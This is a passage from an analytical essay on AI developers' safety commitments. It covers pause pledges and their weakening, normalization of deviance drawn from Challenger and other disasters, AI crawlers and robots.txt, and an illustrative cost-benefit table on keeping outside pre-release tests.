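| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. METR had found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of eight companies, including these four. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had recently endorsed the option of a pause, but according to the review, only if several companies, including some in China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Companies seem to be replacing the duty to pause alone with a joint duty that none of them can breach until the others have agreed to it.

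The grades are less reliable than this finding. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators and relied mostly on what companies chose to publish. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may account for part of any change in grades since the previous edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

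Meanwhile, companies were publishing fuller safety frameworks, partly because laws had begun to require them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets these requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Competitors' conduct threatens those practices most, because no regulator can enforce them.

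OpenAI then became stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework and keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It did not wait for competitors to stop. OpenAI said it was not simply reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, but the incident had made the consequences of carelessness more serious. Evidently, a company that has weakened its promise to pause can still pause when the danger is clear enough.

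### How uneventful releases lower the baseline

The Nicaragua test depends on somebody noticing a departure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains how people can stop noticing, using an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Members of an organisation depart from a safety norm and nothing goes wrong. After this happens enough times, they see the departure as normal, without anyone having decided to be reckless.

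Engineers had found damage to the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, on several flights before the *Challenger* accident. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On 27 January 1986, engineers argued against launching the next morning because cold weather might make the seals fail. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then it expected the engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

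Barkett and colleagues find a similar pattern in two other disasters. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had become used to handling small faults informally, and in 1979 they misunderstood the stuck valve that led to a partial meltdown. Boeing gradually gave flight-control software more power over the 737 MAX, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the regulator was supposed to oversee. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

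Four conditions recur in these cases: pressure to deliver, reassurance from past success, warnings that do not reach the people in charge, and weak independent oversight. Barkett and colleagues see all four at AI companies. Each generation of models released without a catastrophe lowers the baseline for the next, so anyone who wants stricter tests has to explain why the old ones are no longer enough.

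Past success is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every release had a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of ten releases in a row without one. The eleventh model would also be more capable than the others, so their record would be weaker evidence of its safety.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster, because they chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly. They say the cases do not by themselves establish that the same process is under way in AI companies. Revised safety policies and resignations by safety researchers are consistent with drift, but also with organisations that are learning. AI developers also know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

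One suggested way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting is to look at what prompts their revisions. Companies that are learning should make revisions after new information about safety, while drifting companies should make them after competitive events, and their clauses about competitors should become entrenched.

Applied roughly, this test gives mixed results. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three, because the shorter interval had left too little time for thorough work. This looks like learning, although it also made the policy easier to comply with. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 revision both explicitly mention competitors, and Anthropic's appendix has lasted through four further versions. But OpenAI's changes in August followed new evidence of danger and made its rules stricter. There are few revisions to judge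 from, and a company that is drifting might sincerely describe the drift as learning.

The argument also applies to staged access. A developer repeats NASA's mistake if it moves to the next stage unless someone proves the model unsafe. Barkett and colleagues would require evidence of safety before each stage and give someone outside the release team the power to stop the rollout. OpenAI announced on GPT-6 Astra's first day that paying users would get access within days, so moving to the next stage was already the default.

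### Robots.txt

Competition has already weakened one voluntary practice on the web. Robots.txt, which dates from 1994 and has no legal force, is a file that tells crawlers, the programs that automatically collect web pages, which parts of a site to avoid. Plagiarism Today's *Why I’m Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* (2026) describes it as something of a "gentleman's agreement" that was a de facto standard for more than 25 years. Robots.txt protects publishers rather than public safety, but a company that ignores it gains an advantage over those that comply, just as a developer does by skipping a safety test.

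AI companies want web pages to train their models and to answer users' questions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites a Reuters investigation that found substantial evidence of AI companies bypassing robots.txt. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply when its ChatGPT-User program fetches a page, because a person asked for it. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google adopted a similar one for its Google-Agent program in March 2026.

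Under the Nicaragua test, this excuse confirms the rule for ordinary crawling. But in December 2025, OpenAI removed a statement from its documentation that ChatGPT-User complied with robots.txt. A new exception that several large companies share can change a rule, and this one could cover much of the web's traffic if people increasingly read pages through AI assistants. Anthropic says that all three of its bots still comply with robots.txt, so competitors' departures have not ended the practice everywhere.

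Some site owners have stopped resisting AI bots. Plagiarism Today had blocked them in two ways, but its articles were still easily available through every major AI company's tools, and in June 2026 its owner announced that he was giving up for now. The companies may have obtained some articles indirectly, for example from Common Crawl, a web archive that has supplied publishers' articles to AI developers. The owner's decision reflects resignation and does not show that he accepts the companies' right to take the articles.

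Other site owners have turned to enforcement. In December 2024 the internet company Cloudflare launched a tool that converts a site's robots.txt instructions into firewall rules, which block bots that ignore the instructions. Site owners, like Project Zero, can enforce their rule without the offending company's cooperation, whereas outside evaluators of unreleased models need it.

### When is it worth keeping a precaution?

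Suppose two developers each pay for three weeks of outside tests before every release, and then one of them stops. If the other continues, it spends $4 million on the tests and loses $10 million in sales because its rival launches first. But it also earns $9 million from customers who insist on outside tests and reduces its expected liability by $3 million. Continuing therefore leaves it $2 million worse off per release than stopping would.

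Other invented figures, in millions of dollars, give different results:

| Situation | Cost of tests | Sales lost to delay | Sales that depend on tests | Liability avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has stopped | 4 | 10 | 9 | 3 | −2 |
| More customers insist on tests | 4 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Rival's head start matters less | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Rival resumes testing | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
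| Developer switches to one-week tests | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

If the rival resumes testing, the developer has to share the customers who insist on tests, but it no longer loses sales by launching late. It might therefore accept one loss in the hope that criticism will push the rival to resume. Four releases on which both companies test would be worth $16 million to the developer, so risking a $2 million loss is worthwhile if the chance of the rival resuming is above one in eight. This assumes that the rival would never resume if both had stopped. A developer that thinks its competitors won't resume testing doesn't have this reason to accept the loss.

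In the last row, which is the most worrying, the developer does best by cutting the tests to one week, as long as customers cannot tell the difference. The 2026 auditing pledges allow this because they do not define an adequate audit. A count of developers that use outside testers would still include this one, so it would appear to have kept its precaution.
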